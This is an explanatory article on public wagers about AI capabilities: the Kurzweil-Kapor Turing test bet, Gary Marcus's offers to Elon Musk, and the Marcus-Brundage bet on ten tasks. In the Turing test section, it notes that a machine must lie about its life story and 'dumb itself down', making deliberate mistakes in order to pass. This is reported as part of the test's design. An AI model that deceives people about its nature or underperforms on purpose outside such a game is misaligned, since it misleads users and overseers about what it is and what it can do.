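# Public bets on AI capabilities: Kurzweil and Kapor, Gary Marcus and others

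## The 2002 bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor on the Turing test

A public bet on AI is a wager, with published names and terms, on what computers will be able to do by a certain date. Winning money is rarely the main purpose. Predictions are easy to make, and *Wanna Bet?* (Baer, Baker and colleagues, 2002), a feature in *Wired*, observed that people seldom go back to them except to take credit for the few that came true. A stake and a named opponent make a wrong prediction harder to forget.

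Any such bet has to specify a claim, a deadline, the stakes, a judge and the evidence that counts. Some claims are easy to check. In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich bet Julian Simon, a sceptic about resource scarcity, that the prices of five metals would rise within ten years. In 1990 both men could look up the prices, and Simon won. No published figure measures whether "computers will match human intelligence", so the bettors must first turn that claim into conditions that a third person could check. This step is called operationalization, and anything it leaves out has to be dealt with at resolution, when someone decides under the terms who has won.

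Long Bets is a website for registering wagers of this kind. Stewart Brand and Kevin Kelly started it, and the Long Now Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes long-term thinking, runs it. Bettors stake at least $1,000 for at least two years, always at even odds. The winnings go to charity, so bettors mostly risk their reputation. The essayist Gwern, in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, compared the expected value of the available bets with the return on a stock index and judged the site a poor way to raise money for charity.

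The site's first entry, *Bet 1*, by Kapor and Kurzweil (2002), is on whether a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. Mitch Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, predicted that none would. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author of books about the future of computing, took the other side. The total stake of $20,000 will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

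Kapor argued that machines lack the bodies, senses and emotions that shape human memory and identity. In his view, most of what people know about such experience is tacit and has never been written down, so a computer could not learn it even by reading every book. He could imagine a machine getting a perfect score on a college entrance exam, since that calls for recall, but thought that a smart judge trying to expose it would succeed by asking about ordinary human experience.

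Kurzweil argued from trends such as the exponential growth in the price-performance of computing. He estimated that the brain performs about 20 million billion operations a second (100 billion neurons, times 1,000 connections each, times 200 transactions a second), and that ordinary silicon would reach that speed before 2020. He expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain region by region with ever finer scanners. The machine would then need an education, which would proceed at machine speed. In a reply of the same year, *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*, Kurzweil called the point about book learning Kapor's most compelling. He answered that machines would learn from dealing with people and would also have bodies, real or virtual.

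The systems that now come closest to passing the test are large language models, which learn mostly from written text and owe little to brain scans. This counts against the route Kurzweil expected, though not against his date. It counts more heavily against Kapor, who argued that text carries too little of human life. The bet will be decided by whether a machine passes the test in time, regardless of either man's reasons.

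### The rules

Kurzweil and Kapor took months to negotiate the rules of their bet, which Kurzweil published in *A wager on the Turing test* (2002). The rules build on a game that the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1950. In a Turing test, judges converse by text with a hidden machine and hidden humans, called human foils, and try to tell which is which. Turing did not specify how long the conversations should last or how skilled the judges should be. Kurzweil and Kapor set the length but added little about the judges' skill.

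Kurzweil and Kapor first defined "Human" and "Computer". A Human is a biological person, as people understood the term in 2001, with no genetic enhancement and no intelligence added by machines, whether implanted or external. A Computer is any nonbiological intelligence, and it may emulate neurons but may not contain living ones. Taken strictly, the clause about external computers might disqualify anyone who thinks with the help of a phone, which by 2029 will be nearly everyone. A sensible committee would presumably read it as a ban on aids during the test, so that a judge could not paste the candidates' replies into a chatbot and ask for an opinion.

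A committee of three Humans runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor each take a seat or name a designee, and those two members choose a third to hold the middle ground. If they cannot agree, the Long Now Foundation chooses. The committee writes the detailed procedures, aiming mainly to prevent cheating and using Turing's 1950 paper as a guide. It also picks three judges and three foils, and the judges must not know the foils personally or by reputation.

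A trial is one full round of interviews and votes. Each of the three judges interviews each of the four candidates (the computer and three foils) for two hours by instant messaging, for a total of 24 hours. A session has at least three trials, so it includes at least 72 hours of interviews. All candidates should respond in as human a way as they can, and all of them may lie about their histories. The computer has to lie, since an honest answer about its childhood would reveal that it is a computer. Kurzweil noted from the start that a false biography is harder to keep consistent than a true one.

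Kurzweil, any committee member or the Long Now Foundation can call a session before the deadline and supply a computer for it. If Kurzweil or a committee member calls an early session, they must find the money for it. The foundation does not have to run more than two sessions before the last one in 2029. The expense is the only disadvantage to Kurzweil of a failed session, because he wins if a machine passes at any time before the end of 2029.

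Kurzweil and Kapor can change the rules by agreement, and the committee can change them if either man is unavailable. Any change must rest on one of four grounds: the rules contradict themselves, depart from Turing's intent of detecting human-level intelligence, are unfair, or cannot be carried out. The second and third grounds leave considerable room for interpretation.

### What counts as a pass

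To pass, the computer must meet two conditions. First, each judge marks every candidate as human or machine after the interviews, and at least two of the three judges must mark the computer as human. Second, each judge ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed the median rank of at least two of the three human foils.

The second condition is easier to see with numbers. Suppose the judges rank the candidates like this:

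| | Computer | Foil 1 | Foil 2 | Foil 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Judge B | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Judge C | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Median | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The computer ties with foil 3 and trails the other two, so it fails. If judge A swaps the computer and foil 2, giving the computer a 3 and the foil a 2, the computer's median rises to 3 and foil 2's falls to 2. The computer then passes, with a median of 3 against the foils' 4, 2 and 2. One judge has reversed the result of 24 hours of interviews by swapping two adjacent ranks.

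If the judges could not tell the computer from the human foils, it would fail the rank test as often as a fourth human in its place. To pass, its median rank must equal or beat those of at least two of the three foils. In every trial, the two candidates with the best median ranks meet this condition, and ties can let a third through. An indistinguishable computer is as likely as any foil to be in the top two, so its chance of passing the rank test in one trial is at least one half, and somewhat more because of ties, but still well short of certain.

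The human-or-machine vote is easier for the computer to pass. If each judge knows that there is one machine and marks a candidate at random, the computer has a 3/4 chance of being judged human by any one judge and a 27/32 chance, or about 84%, of being judged human by at least two of the three. Judges may mark more than one candidate as a machine, or none, so the true figure depends on how suspicious they are.

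The general rules don't specify how many trials of a session the computer has to pass. Suppose a machine has a one-half chance of passing each of three independent trials. Its probability of success is 7/8 if it needs to pass only one, 1/2 if it needs two, and 1/8 if it needs all three. The wording attaches both conditions to a single set of votes, so the literal reading is that passing one trial wins the bet. That would strongly favor Kurzweil, especially since three trials are only the minimum. But it is hard to see why anyone would require three trials and then ignore two of them. The committee would have to settle this, and since each bettor has one seat, the third member would probably decide.

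The choice of judges may matter even more. The committee appoints them "using its best judgment", with no test of skill. In his essay, Kapor assumes a clever, hostile interrogator, while Turing, in a 1952 broadcast, wanted people who were not experts on machines. Under these rules, a judge could be a psychology student who has never tried to trip up a chatbot or an engineer who does so for a living, and the two would in effect be running different tests.

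### How close machines have come

People first congratulated Kurzweil on winning the bet in June 2014, when the University of Reading announced that a chatbot named Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. The program posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy writing in his second language. According to Business Insider's *Ray Kurzweil Says He Didn't Actually Win The Longest-Running Bet* (2014), it convinced 33% of 30 judges in five-minute chats. The organisers took their 30% threshold from a forecast in Turing's paper of how well computers would do in fifty years, but Turing never proposed it as a pass mark. The blog post *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014) pointed out that the judges had correctly identified the machine almost 70% of the time.

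In *My view on the chatbot claiming to pass the Turing test*, Kurzweil (2014) did not claim victory in the bet. He argued that judges make allowances for a child with shaky English that they would not make for an adult, and that five minutes is enough to fool a naive judge. When he asked the program how many marbles are in a bowl after two are added to two, it replied "Not too many" and said it had forgotten the number. He had expected premature announcements of this kind, and had written years earlier that he would probably be among those debunking them.

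The claim that Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen made in 2025 and published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026 is much harder to dismiss. Their interrogators chatted with a human and a machine at the same time and then said which was the human, so random guessing would pick each one 50% of the time. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports that in five-minute games, interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, far more often than the actual humans, and Meta's LLaMA-3.1-405B 56% of the time. Both models had a "persona" prompt telling them to play a particular kind of person (young, introverted, fond of slang). Without it, interrogators picked GPT-4.5 36% of the time. They picked ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

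Interrogators had only five minutes to split between two conversations, and Jones and Bergen ran a replication with 15 minutes. GPT-4.5 was no longer available, so they used GPT-5, which interrogators took for the human in 59% of games, compared with 73% for GPT-4.5. The drop may reflect the extra time or the change of model, and the design cannot separate the two. LLaMA is better for judging the effect of extra time because it appeared in both versions. It scored 56% in both, so tripling the time did not help interrogators identify it.

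In *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2026), Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues got nearly the opposite result. They removed the time limit and put participants in separate rooms at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. In 37 games against GPT-4-Turbo, only one interrogator mistook the machine for the human. For comparison, they also ran Turing's original parlour game, in which a man pretends to be a woman. Interrogators were right in only 16 of those 37 games. The researchers concluded that claims that a machine has passed the test are premature and that short time limits may explain them.

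Their own data give that explanation little support. Games against the computer lasted about 14 minutes on average, roughly as long as in the Jones and Bergen replication, and duration did not predict whether an interrogator answered correctly, although with only one error in 37 games there was almost nothing to predict. The model and its prompt seem likelier causes. Temtsin and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo, a 2023 model, because it cost less than GPT-4. They told it to pose as a student but to write formally, in at most two sentences. Jones and Bergen had also found that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, did badly without a persona: interrogators chose it as the human 21% of the time. The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Interrogators catch an older model told to write formally, but they often fail to catch a newer one with a good persona, at least in games of about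 15 minutes.

Neither study can resolve the bet, because only a session under the agreed rules counts and the committee convened neither experiment. The tests also differ greatly in substance. A judge in the bet gets 120 minutes with each candidate, sixteen times the seven and a half minutes allowed by a 15-minute session split evenly between two conversations. The judge also meets three foils instead of one and must rank them all. Kurzweil told the Lex Fridman Podcast, in the episode *Ray Kurzweil*, that he did not think a test of about 15 minutes was sufficient. Nobody appears to have published results from two-hour interviews with a current model, which would be the best evidence of how the bet will turn out in 2029.

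Another problem with the test, which Turing himself raised in the 1950 paper, is that an interrogator could identify a machine because its arithmetic was too accurate. He answered that the machine would make mistakes on purpose. Bergen attributes the models' success to the kind of mistakes people make, and thinks the test increasingly measures humanlikeness rather than intelligence. A machine that knows too much or answers too fast reveals itself. Kurzweil accepts this, and said in an interview in TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 851 Transcript* (2025) that an AI would have to "dumb itself down" to pass. So if Kurzweil loses in 2029, the reason could be that machines still fall short of people, or that they have surpassed people and failed to hide it. The bet's terms treat the two alike, although the 2002 argument was only about whether machines would fall short.

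### Where the bet stands

As of April 2026, Long Bets had not posted a session or a result. Kurzweil has not changed his date. In the same 2025 interview, he called the Turing test poorly defined, although he had spent months defining it. He described a period of about five years in which some people would say that machines pass and others would not believe it, and said that everyone would believe it by 2029. He thought models were still developing a consistent personality. Kapor has no comparable recent statement on record.

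Forecasters favour Kurzweil, but by different margins. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, put the bet to the forecasting site Metaculus, where 525 forecasters gave Kurzweil an 85% chance in October 2025. At that time, the site's median date for a first pass of a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test, which sounds much like the test in the bet, was May 2029. That date implies only slightly better than even odds of a pass before 2030. On Manifold, a play-money prediction market, *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* stood at 60% in July 2025, and in November *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* listed two related markets at 52% and 55%. At even stakes, a bettor needs a better than 50% chance of winning to expect a gain, so on the lower figures Kurzweil's side of the bet is barely worth taking.

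One doubt is whether anyone will enter a suitable machine. A trader commenting on Manifold's *AGI When?* argued that no one will ever train an AI to lie as thoroughly as the test requires, so Kurzweil should lose under a literal reading of the terms. The persona results count against this, since Jones and Bergen needed only a prompt, and Jones says it is relatively easy to make these models pass for people. But keeping up a false life story through two hours of hostile questions, with three judges in turn, is harder, and the trader may be right about that. The same trader thought that one of the two men might simply concede. Long Bets first asks the bettors whether they agree on the outcome and adjudicates only if they don't, so a concession by either man could settle the bet without any interviews.

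## Gary Marcus's offers to Elon Musk and his bet on robotaxis

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of large language models, has offered to bet against three of Elon Musk's forecasts about AI. Musk, the head of Tesla, has not accepted any of the offers.

### The five tasks of 2022

At the end of May 2022, Musk wrote on Twitter that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the range of human intellectual abilities, would most likely arrive by 2029. Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, replied with an open letter offering a $100,000 bet. He thought the term AGI too vague to bet on, so he listed five things that he predicted AI would not be able to do in 2029:

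1. watch a film and explain accurately what is going on, including the characters' conflicts and motives;
2. read a novel and reliably answer questions about it that go beyond the literal text;
3. work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen;
4. reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language specification or from talking with a non-expert, without gluing existing libraries together;
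5. turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a symbolic form that a computer can check.

Musk would win if AI could do at least three of the five tasks. Marcus had adapted the list from one that he and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, wrote at the request of someone working with Metaculus. Within days, Vivek Wadhwa, who writes about technology, matched the stake, and other backers brought the total to $500,000, according to *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022). Kevin Kelly offered to host the bet beside Kurzweil and Kapor's.

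Marcus's main argument in the letter was that AI systems learn from huge amounts of data, so they do well in common situations and badly in unusual ones. A few weeks earlier, a Tesla using its "summon" feature had driven into a $3 million jet at a mostly empty airport. The words "reliably" and "arbitrary" in the list reflect this argument, since a robot that cooks well in ten familiar kitchens may still fail in an unfamiliar one.

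The offer did not specify whether "in 2029" meant the start or the end of the year, or whether one system had to do all three tasks. Manifold's *By 2029, will any AI be able to read a novel* notes the first ambiguity and uses the end of the year. In June 2024 Marcus added that one system had to do all three tasks, since three separate systems "would obviously not count as general". Nobody had accepted the bet, so he could still add this condition two years after making the offer.

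Marcus ordered the tasks from those most people find easiest to those that need great expertise, and the last two are hard even for experts. Few professional programmers could reliably write 10,000 lines without a bug, and a commenter on Manifold argued that an average mathematics PhD could not do the proof task. Cooking is the only task that needs a body, and robots are far behind at it, so an AI would probably have to do at least one of the last two tasks for Musk to win. Musk would then lose the bet if AI had only the abilities of an ordinary adult, even though many people would call that AGI.

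### How forecasters rewrote the tasks

By mid-June 2022 Matthew Barnett, who had earlier posted the Kurzweil bet on Metaculus, had added all five tasks to the site. The blog Astral Codex Ten (2022) reported that forecasters favoured Musk's side, and suggested that anyone else with $500,000 could expect to profit by taking his place.

In January 2025, forecasters gave a 96% chance that AI would achieve more than two of the five tasks before 2030, according to the related questions shown with Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. They gave the proof task 90%. A month earlier, Metaculus' *Will AI be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions* and the film question had both stood at 99%. The code task was at 95% in November 2025, among the questions related to LordNPython's *When will a free and public AI be able to write* (2023). The forecast for Barnett's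 *Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook* was much lower, at 27% in October 2024.

Cooking hardly affects the result. Even if no robot learns to cook, AI has about a 99% chance of managing at least three of the other four tasks, assuming those four forecasts are independent. The 96% figure is slightly lower, as one would expect if the tasks are correlated. For example, a judge who reads "reliably" strictly could fail AI on several of them at once.

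Much therefore depends on how the questions handle Marcus's strictest words. Manifold's *Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook* reproduces Barnett's terms for the cooking task. A robot must prepare at least twenty non-trivial dishes in at least three kitchens it has not seen in training, taking no more than 130% of a professional's average time. It gets up to a week to learn its way around and must fail no more than 1% of the time.

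Twenty dishes are far too few to establish a failure rate of 1%. A robot that ruins one dish in twenty still has a 36% chance of cooking all twenty without a failure. To be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1%, a tester would need about 300 successful dishes in a row. Metaculus' administrators would therefore have to use their discretion to decide whether a robot qualifies.

The code task has a different problem, since passing a set of tests cannot show that a long program has no bugs. Manifold's *In 2029, will any AI be able to construct "reasonably" bug-free code* describes the original requirement as "silly" and "untestable", relaxes it as the title indicates, and leaves the judging to the market's creator. Traders gave that version an 80% chance in 2025. For the proof task, Manifold's *In 2029, will any AI be able to take an arbitrary proof* replaces "arbitrary" with at least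 75% of the proofs posted in the mathematics categories of the preprint server arXiv in 2029.

These changes make the questions easier to settle, but they also leave out much of Marcus's argument. A program that converts the more routine three quarters of proofs and fails on the strangest quarter would satisfy the Manifold question, yet it would also show the weakness with rare cases that he described in his letter.

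Recent results on the tasks are also open to dispute. In 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had reimplemented a bioinformatics program of about 16,000 lines. The model had no access to the original code or the internet, and Epoch checked the result with tests the model had not seen. This is very strong evidence that AI can write software on the scale Marcus had in mind. But copying an existing program's behaviour is a different task from working out what a non-expert wants, and one success does not show that the model can do either reliably.

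*MovieRecapsQA* (Shaar, 2026) tested how well seven models that handle both video and text could answer questions about films. All seven scored lowest on questions that depended on the visuals, and removing the video often made their answers more factual. The models received the dialogue as text, so part of their performance came from reading. Marcus's terms require an AI that can "watch" a film but do not specify whether it may have a transcript.

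Forecasters' answers to a separate question suggest that the list is easier than AGI. In October 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus for the first general AI system, as that question defines it, was November 2030, so forecasters thought such a system somewhat less likely than not to appear before 2030. Musk's side could therefore win the 2022 bet even if his prediction failed by another reasonable definition of AGI.

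### The offers of 2024 and 2026

In April 2024, speaking on X, Musk guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human" by around the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet $1 million against it. The investor Damion Hankejh proposed raising the stake to $10 million, and Marcus offered Musk the larger bet in another open letter, *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*. The stake was a hundred times Marcus's first offer in 2022, but he named no tasks or judge in the letter.

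Musk's phrase could mean at least two things. An AI might count as smarter than any one human if it beat each person on some overall measure, or only if it beat every specialist at their own specialty. By the end of 2025, chatbots could recall far more facts than any person but still made mistakes few adults would make. A judge would have needed a set of tasks, human scores to beat and a rule for weighing strengths against weaknesses. Marcus and Musk would also have had to agree on whether a company's unreleased system counted.

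One reader commenting on Marcus's blog thought none of this would matter, because human-level AI would be "pretty obvious". That may be true of a machine that is better than people at everything. But a bet with a fixed deadline could easily fall due earlier, when a machine was better at most things and worse at some, and the two sides would then dispute who had won.

On 31 August 2026, Musk forecast that by the end of 2027 AI would do "anything digital (that doesn't require shaping atoms) at a superhuman level". In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) says that he offered Musk a $1 million bet in 2024 and again after this forecast, and that Musk responded to neither offer. In Marcus's view, Musk had simply postponed the deadline of his old prediction by two years.

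The wording also changed in ways that help a sceptic. Musk dropped "my guess" and "probably", and he replaced an undefined comparison of smartness with a claim about every digital task. A single digital task that people still did better would refute it. The bettors would still have to agree on what "superhuman" means for tasks without an objective score, such as Marcus's example of writing a Pulitzer-worthy novel. But they could have reused the list from 2022. Four of its five tasks are digital, so if Musk is right, AI will have done enough of them to meet the list's threshold two years before the original deadline.

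### What an ignored offer shows

Wadhwa and Marcus argued in 2022 that Musk should take the bet if he believed his forecast, and otherwise admit that it was a hunch. The Next Web (2022) called him "the world's richest blusterer". Wadhwa and Marcus's argument has some force because, at even stakes, someone who thinks AGI will "most likely" arrive in time should expect to gain from the bet, provided that the five tasks fairly represent AGI.

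But the gain would have meant almost nothing to Musk. If he put his chance of winning at 70%, his expected profit on a $500,000 stake would have been $200,000, a millionth of a $200 billion fortune. He would have had to negotiate rules, which took Kurzweil and Kapor months, and give a critic several years of publicity. Wadhwa and Marcus called the sum "chump change" for him. He might also have objected to a list his opponent had written.

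Musk's silence would be good evidence that he doubts his own forecasts only if a doubter were much more likely than a believer to stay silent. Given those downsides, he would probably have ignored the offers whether or not he believed his forecasts. His repeated silence adds little evidence, because the same reasons applied each time.

Musk has not responded, so he has not committed himself to terms and remains free to change the date or the claim. His record is better evidence than his silence of how far to trust his forecasts, and it can be checked without a bet. Marcus wrote in his 2022 letter that Musk had said in 2015 that truly self-driving cars were two years away and had made much the same prediction every year since.

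In 2022 Marcus offered to bet $100,000 on a list specific enough to hold him to. His later offers were bigger but less risky for him, since Musk had already ignored one and there were no agreed terms under which Marcus could lose. A more demanding test of his views came at the end of 2024, when Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, announced an accepted bet on ten tasks.

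### The robotaxi bet with Nathan Young

Marcus also made a bet with the forecaster Nathan Young on "the progress of Waymo vs Tesla robotaxis", according to Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Nathan Young* (2025). Waymo is the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent. The Metaculus question opened on 25 June 2025, the month in which Tesla launched a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas. It closes on 31 December 2026 and is scheduled to resolve on 1 March 2027. In 2025 the forecast stood at 66% for Marcus, 27% for Young and 8% for some other outcome, but only eight people had made a forecast, so those figures are weak evidence of who will win.

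A bet on "progress" is hard to settle because the result depends on how progress is measured. Waymo was far ahead in fleet size in late November 2025, when Sherwood News counted more than 2,500 Waymo vehicles across the United States and about 150 Tesla robotaxis, which still had safety operators in the front seat. A measure of growth could favour Tesla, which started from almost nothing. Musk said that Waymo "never really had a chance".

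Other wagers on the rivalry between Tesla and Waymo show which terms a bet that counts services has to define. Manifold's *Tesla has more fully autonomous rides than Waymo in 2026?* excludes rides in which a person in the car uses the controls or watches the road ready to intervene, as well as rides over trivial distances or on fixed tracks. It counts rides in any Tesla, not only those in the robotaxi service. As worded, it would also allow someone to steer the car from a remote office. Traders gave Tesla a 13% chance in May 2026.

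Even careful definitions can fail to cover what a company does. Manifold's *Will we conclude Tesla launched level 4 robotaxis in summer 2025?* (2025) depended on whether the cars drove without human supervision. Tesla then put safety monitors in the passenger seat, which "no one anticipated" when the market opened. Traders disagreed about whether a monitor counted as supervision, and some on each side thought the answer was obvious.

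A wager on the betting site Polymarket had a different problem, because its terms required a service open to the public and Tesla was carrying only invited riders. As Fortune (2025) pointed out, Musk could have changed the outcome at once by opening the service to everyone in Austin. Doing so would not have required any improvement in the cars' driving.

A count of rides or vehicles depends not only on how well the cars drive but also on permits, money, demand and how much risk a company will accept. Tesla could have software as good as Waymo's and still lose on rides because it had fewer approved cars, or win by accepting more accidents. But a large service tests reliability in a way that a demonstration cannot. A robot cook could meet Metaculus's criteria with twenty dishes, whereas Waymo's cars had carried riders 96 million miles without a driver by late 2025, according to Jeff Dean, Google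 DeepMind's chief scientist. Over that distance, cars meet many of the rare situations that Marcus expected AI to fail in.

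## The bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage on AI at the end of 2027

Unlike Musk, Miles Brundage agreed on terms with Marcus. Brundage, an AI policy researcher who expected rapid progress, had left OpenAI in October 2024 after six years. On 30 December 2024, he and Marcus announced a bet on ten tasks. If AI systems can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If not, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

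Marcus had published most of the tasks in 2023 and 2024, in one list meant to define AGI and another meant to define intelligence on a par with leading humans. Four of them are versions of tasks he had offered Musk in 2022. The two men sorted the ten into three levels:

- **Ordinary adults:** follow a new mainstream film, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions; answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text; write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious inventions; learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it.
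- **Experts:** write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, on the same terms as in 2022.
- **The most proficient humans:** write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries; convert arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

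AI must do the books, screenplays and discoveries "with little or no human involvement".

### What the odds mean

Brundage risks $20,000 to win $2,000. If his chance of winning is *p*, he breaks even on average when $2,000 × *p* = $20,000 × (1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 20,000/22,000, or about 91%. Marcus breaks even on average if his chance of winning is about 9%.

An update to the announcement warns readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. The warning is sound because, at those odds, someone who was 20% sure that AI would fall short would be happy to take his side, as would someone who was 99% sure.

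The odds are also weaker evidence of Brundage's confidence than they look. Both men promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, so charities will receive $22,000 and the winner will choose where it goes. If Brundage would have given away $20,000 anyway and doesn't much mind which charity gets it, he has little to lose except his reputation.

### Why eight out of ten is a high threshold

Even if AI can do the other seven tasks, Brundage loses unless it can also produce prize-calibre books, screenplays or discoveries.

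If AI has a 30% chance of completing each of the three hardest tasks and a 95% chance of completing each of the other seven, and the outcomes are independent, Brundage has about a 52% chance of winning. For him to break even, AI would need about a 73% chance of completing each of the three hardest tasks.

The real chances would be correlated, since a better model would improve at most of the tasks and a strict panel would probably be strict about all of them. This correlation helps Brundage on the seven easier tasks, because he will usually need all of them, but hurts him on the three hardest, where he needs one success and would do better with three independent chances. If those three always succeeded or failed together, his 52% would drop to about 30%.

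Several readers commenting on Marcus and Brundage's announcement objected that the bet's standard goes well beyond general intelligence, since hardly anyone can write a Pulitzer-calibre book. Other definitions of AGI support this objection. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), for example, sets the bar at a well-educated adult and divides intelligence into abilities such as memory, visual processing and speed.

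Marcus and Brundage wrote only that success at eight tasks would be "strong evidence" of generality. That is reasonable, but failure would not be strong evidence against generality. Many people would count an AI as AGI if it did the seven easier tasks but no prize-calibre work, and Brundage would still lose. The bet is a better test of a stronger claim Brundage made in 2025, collected in Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, that by the end of 2027 there would be "something pretty clearly superhuman in most respects".

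### How the terms handle vague tasks

Words like "engaging" and "paradigm-shifting" have no agreed measure, so Marcus and Brundage left their interpretation to a panel of judges with "broad discretion". The judges may consult anyone and take months to decide. Marcus and Brundage must agree on the judges, and the terms include no fallback if they can't. Kurzweil and Kapor, by contrast, gave the Long Now Foundation the final say over the third member of their committee.

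Marcus said in a comment that he would accept "hard to say", with considerations in each direction, as an AI's answer about a film with a deliberately ambiguous ending. He is not a judge of the bet.

The panel has to decide what is technically feasible. As a guide, the terms allow about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work for each task. AI can therefore get credit for a task that no company has attempted, for instance because there is no money in it. This helps Brundage, but the judges may have to guess the results of attempts that never took place, and the terms don't specify who has the burden of proof. The judges could test an AI on a new film or pay for a screenplay, but they could hardly order a Nobel-calibre discovery, since nobody knows beforehand which problems can be solved.

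The systems only have to "exist", so an unreleased model would seem to count, although the judges could not test it without its owner's help. Developers may also tailor a system to a task to some degree, much as a person would study screenplays before writing one. Ten completely separate systems would not count, nor would a system built from scratch for a single task. This is looser than the condition Marcus added to his 2022 offer, which required a single system to do everything.

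Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks because progress in hardware is unpredictable and Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. This removed cooking, which forecasters had considered by far the least likely of the 2022 tasks for AI to accomplish. A later clarification made another task harder by requiring biographies and obituaries to match those in the *New York Times* in length and quality, a standard few "ordinary adults" could meet.

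They changed the mathematics task the most. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, raised concerns about it and discussed them with Ernest Davis, who had originally framed the task. Under the amended terms, an AI must convert all 20 of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. The papers may rely only on results that are already in libraries of formal mathematics, or that the AI can trace back to those libraries by reading at most *N* further pages. In June 2026, *N* was still "TBA".

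The amendment removes the papers with the most missing groundwork but leaves almost no room for error. An AI that could convert 97% of eligible papers would still have a 46% chance of failing at least one of the 20. A published proof may also contain a mistake, in which case no faithful conversion would pass the checker. The judges keep the final say and may have to use it.

One reader objected that the bet was "open to cherry picking", because an AI might write a single clean legal brief by luck. Only the novel and code tasks include the word "reliably", so the judges would have to decide how many successes the other tasks need.

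### The tasks in late 2026

When the bet began, Marcus predicted in *25 AI Predictions for 2025* that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, and said he wouldn't be shocked if none were reliably solved. A year later, he counted this prediction as correct in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*. Taylor agreed in *2025 in AI predictions*, but commented that AI could "perhaps" pass the reading task.

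On 2 September 2026, Marcus wrote that the number solved "still looks to be approximately zero". He didn't score the tasks individually. No panel has tested any of them, but the bet's terms depend on what AI could do if someone tried. The evidence about that differs greatly from task to task.

The novel-reading task is the safest for Brundage, and Metaculus forecasters were already almost certain about the 2022 version. The film task is less certain because the models tested in MovieRecapsQA struggled with visuals.

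On legal briefs, Stanford HAI's *Stanford AI experts predict what will happen in 2026* mentions a benchmark that researchers built from documented cases of AI hallucination and used in tracking generative AI across four US state courts. These cases show that AI has invented things, but not how often current models do so or whether a careful system could avoid it. A system with a legal database could check that every cited case exists before finishing the brief. Obituaries are harder to check because no database covers everything a person did.

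The best evidence on long programs comes from MirrorCode, the benchmark behind Epoch AI's 16,000-line result. Epoch built it with METR, another group that measures AI capabilities. Models must rebuild 25 real programs, which they can run, without seeing the code. Clark reports in *Import AI 466* that 17 of the 25 had at least one perfect run, and that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a 61,000-line program. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts the best single model's score at 56%, which is a better guide to reliability than each program's best run by any model.

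Rebuilding the 16,000-line program cost $100–400. At $400 each, $1 million would pay for 2,500 attempts, so a team could afford to fail very often if it could recognise the bug-free version. In MirrorCode the team could compare each attempt with the original program, but a non-expert asking for a new program, as the task allows, has no original to use for comparison.

The proof task has become one of Brundage's stronger ones, although he and Marcus placed it at the highest level. According to *hurtling through 2026*, by August 2026 AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, and formal proof checkers had verified the results. Converting someone else's paper into a checkable form is somewhat different, because people skip steps they find obvious. But a model that can write new mathematics in that form has most of the skills it needs. The requirement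 to succeed on 20 out of 20 is probably a bigger obstacle than the mathematics.

### Would a mathematical breakthrough count as a Nobel-calibre discovery?

The most important evidence arrived after Marcus wrote "approximately zero". On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical papers produced by an unreleased model. Later that month, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a basic problem in logic, takes exponential time to solve. Computer scientists had relied on the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input.

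A panel would have good grounds to accept this as the discovery Brundage needs. The result overturned a standard assumption of the field, so "paradigm-shifting" is a fair description, and the model worked alone on the central step. Computer science has no Nobel Prize, but "Nobel-caliber" describes a level of importance. One reader of the announcement also noted that the team behind AlphaFold, an AI that predicts protein structures, had just won a Nobel.

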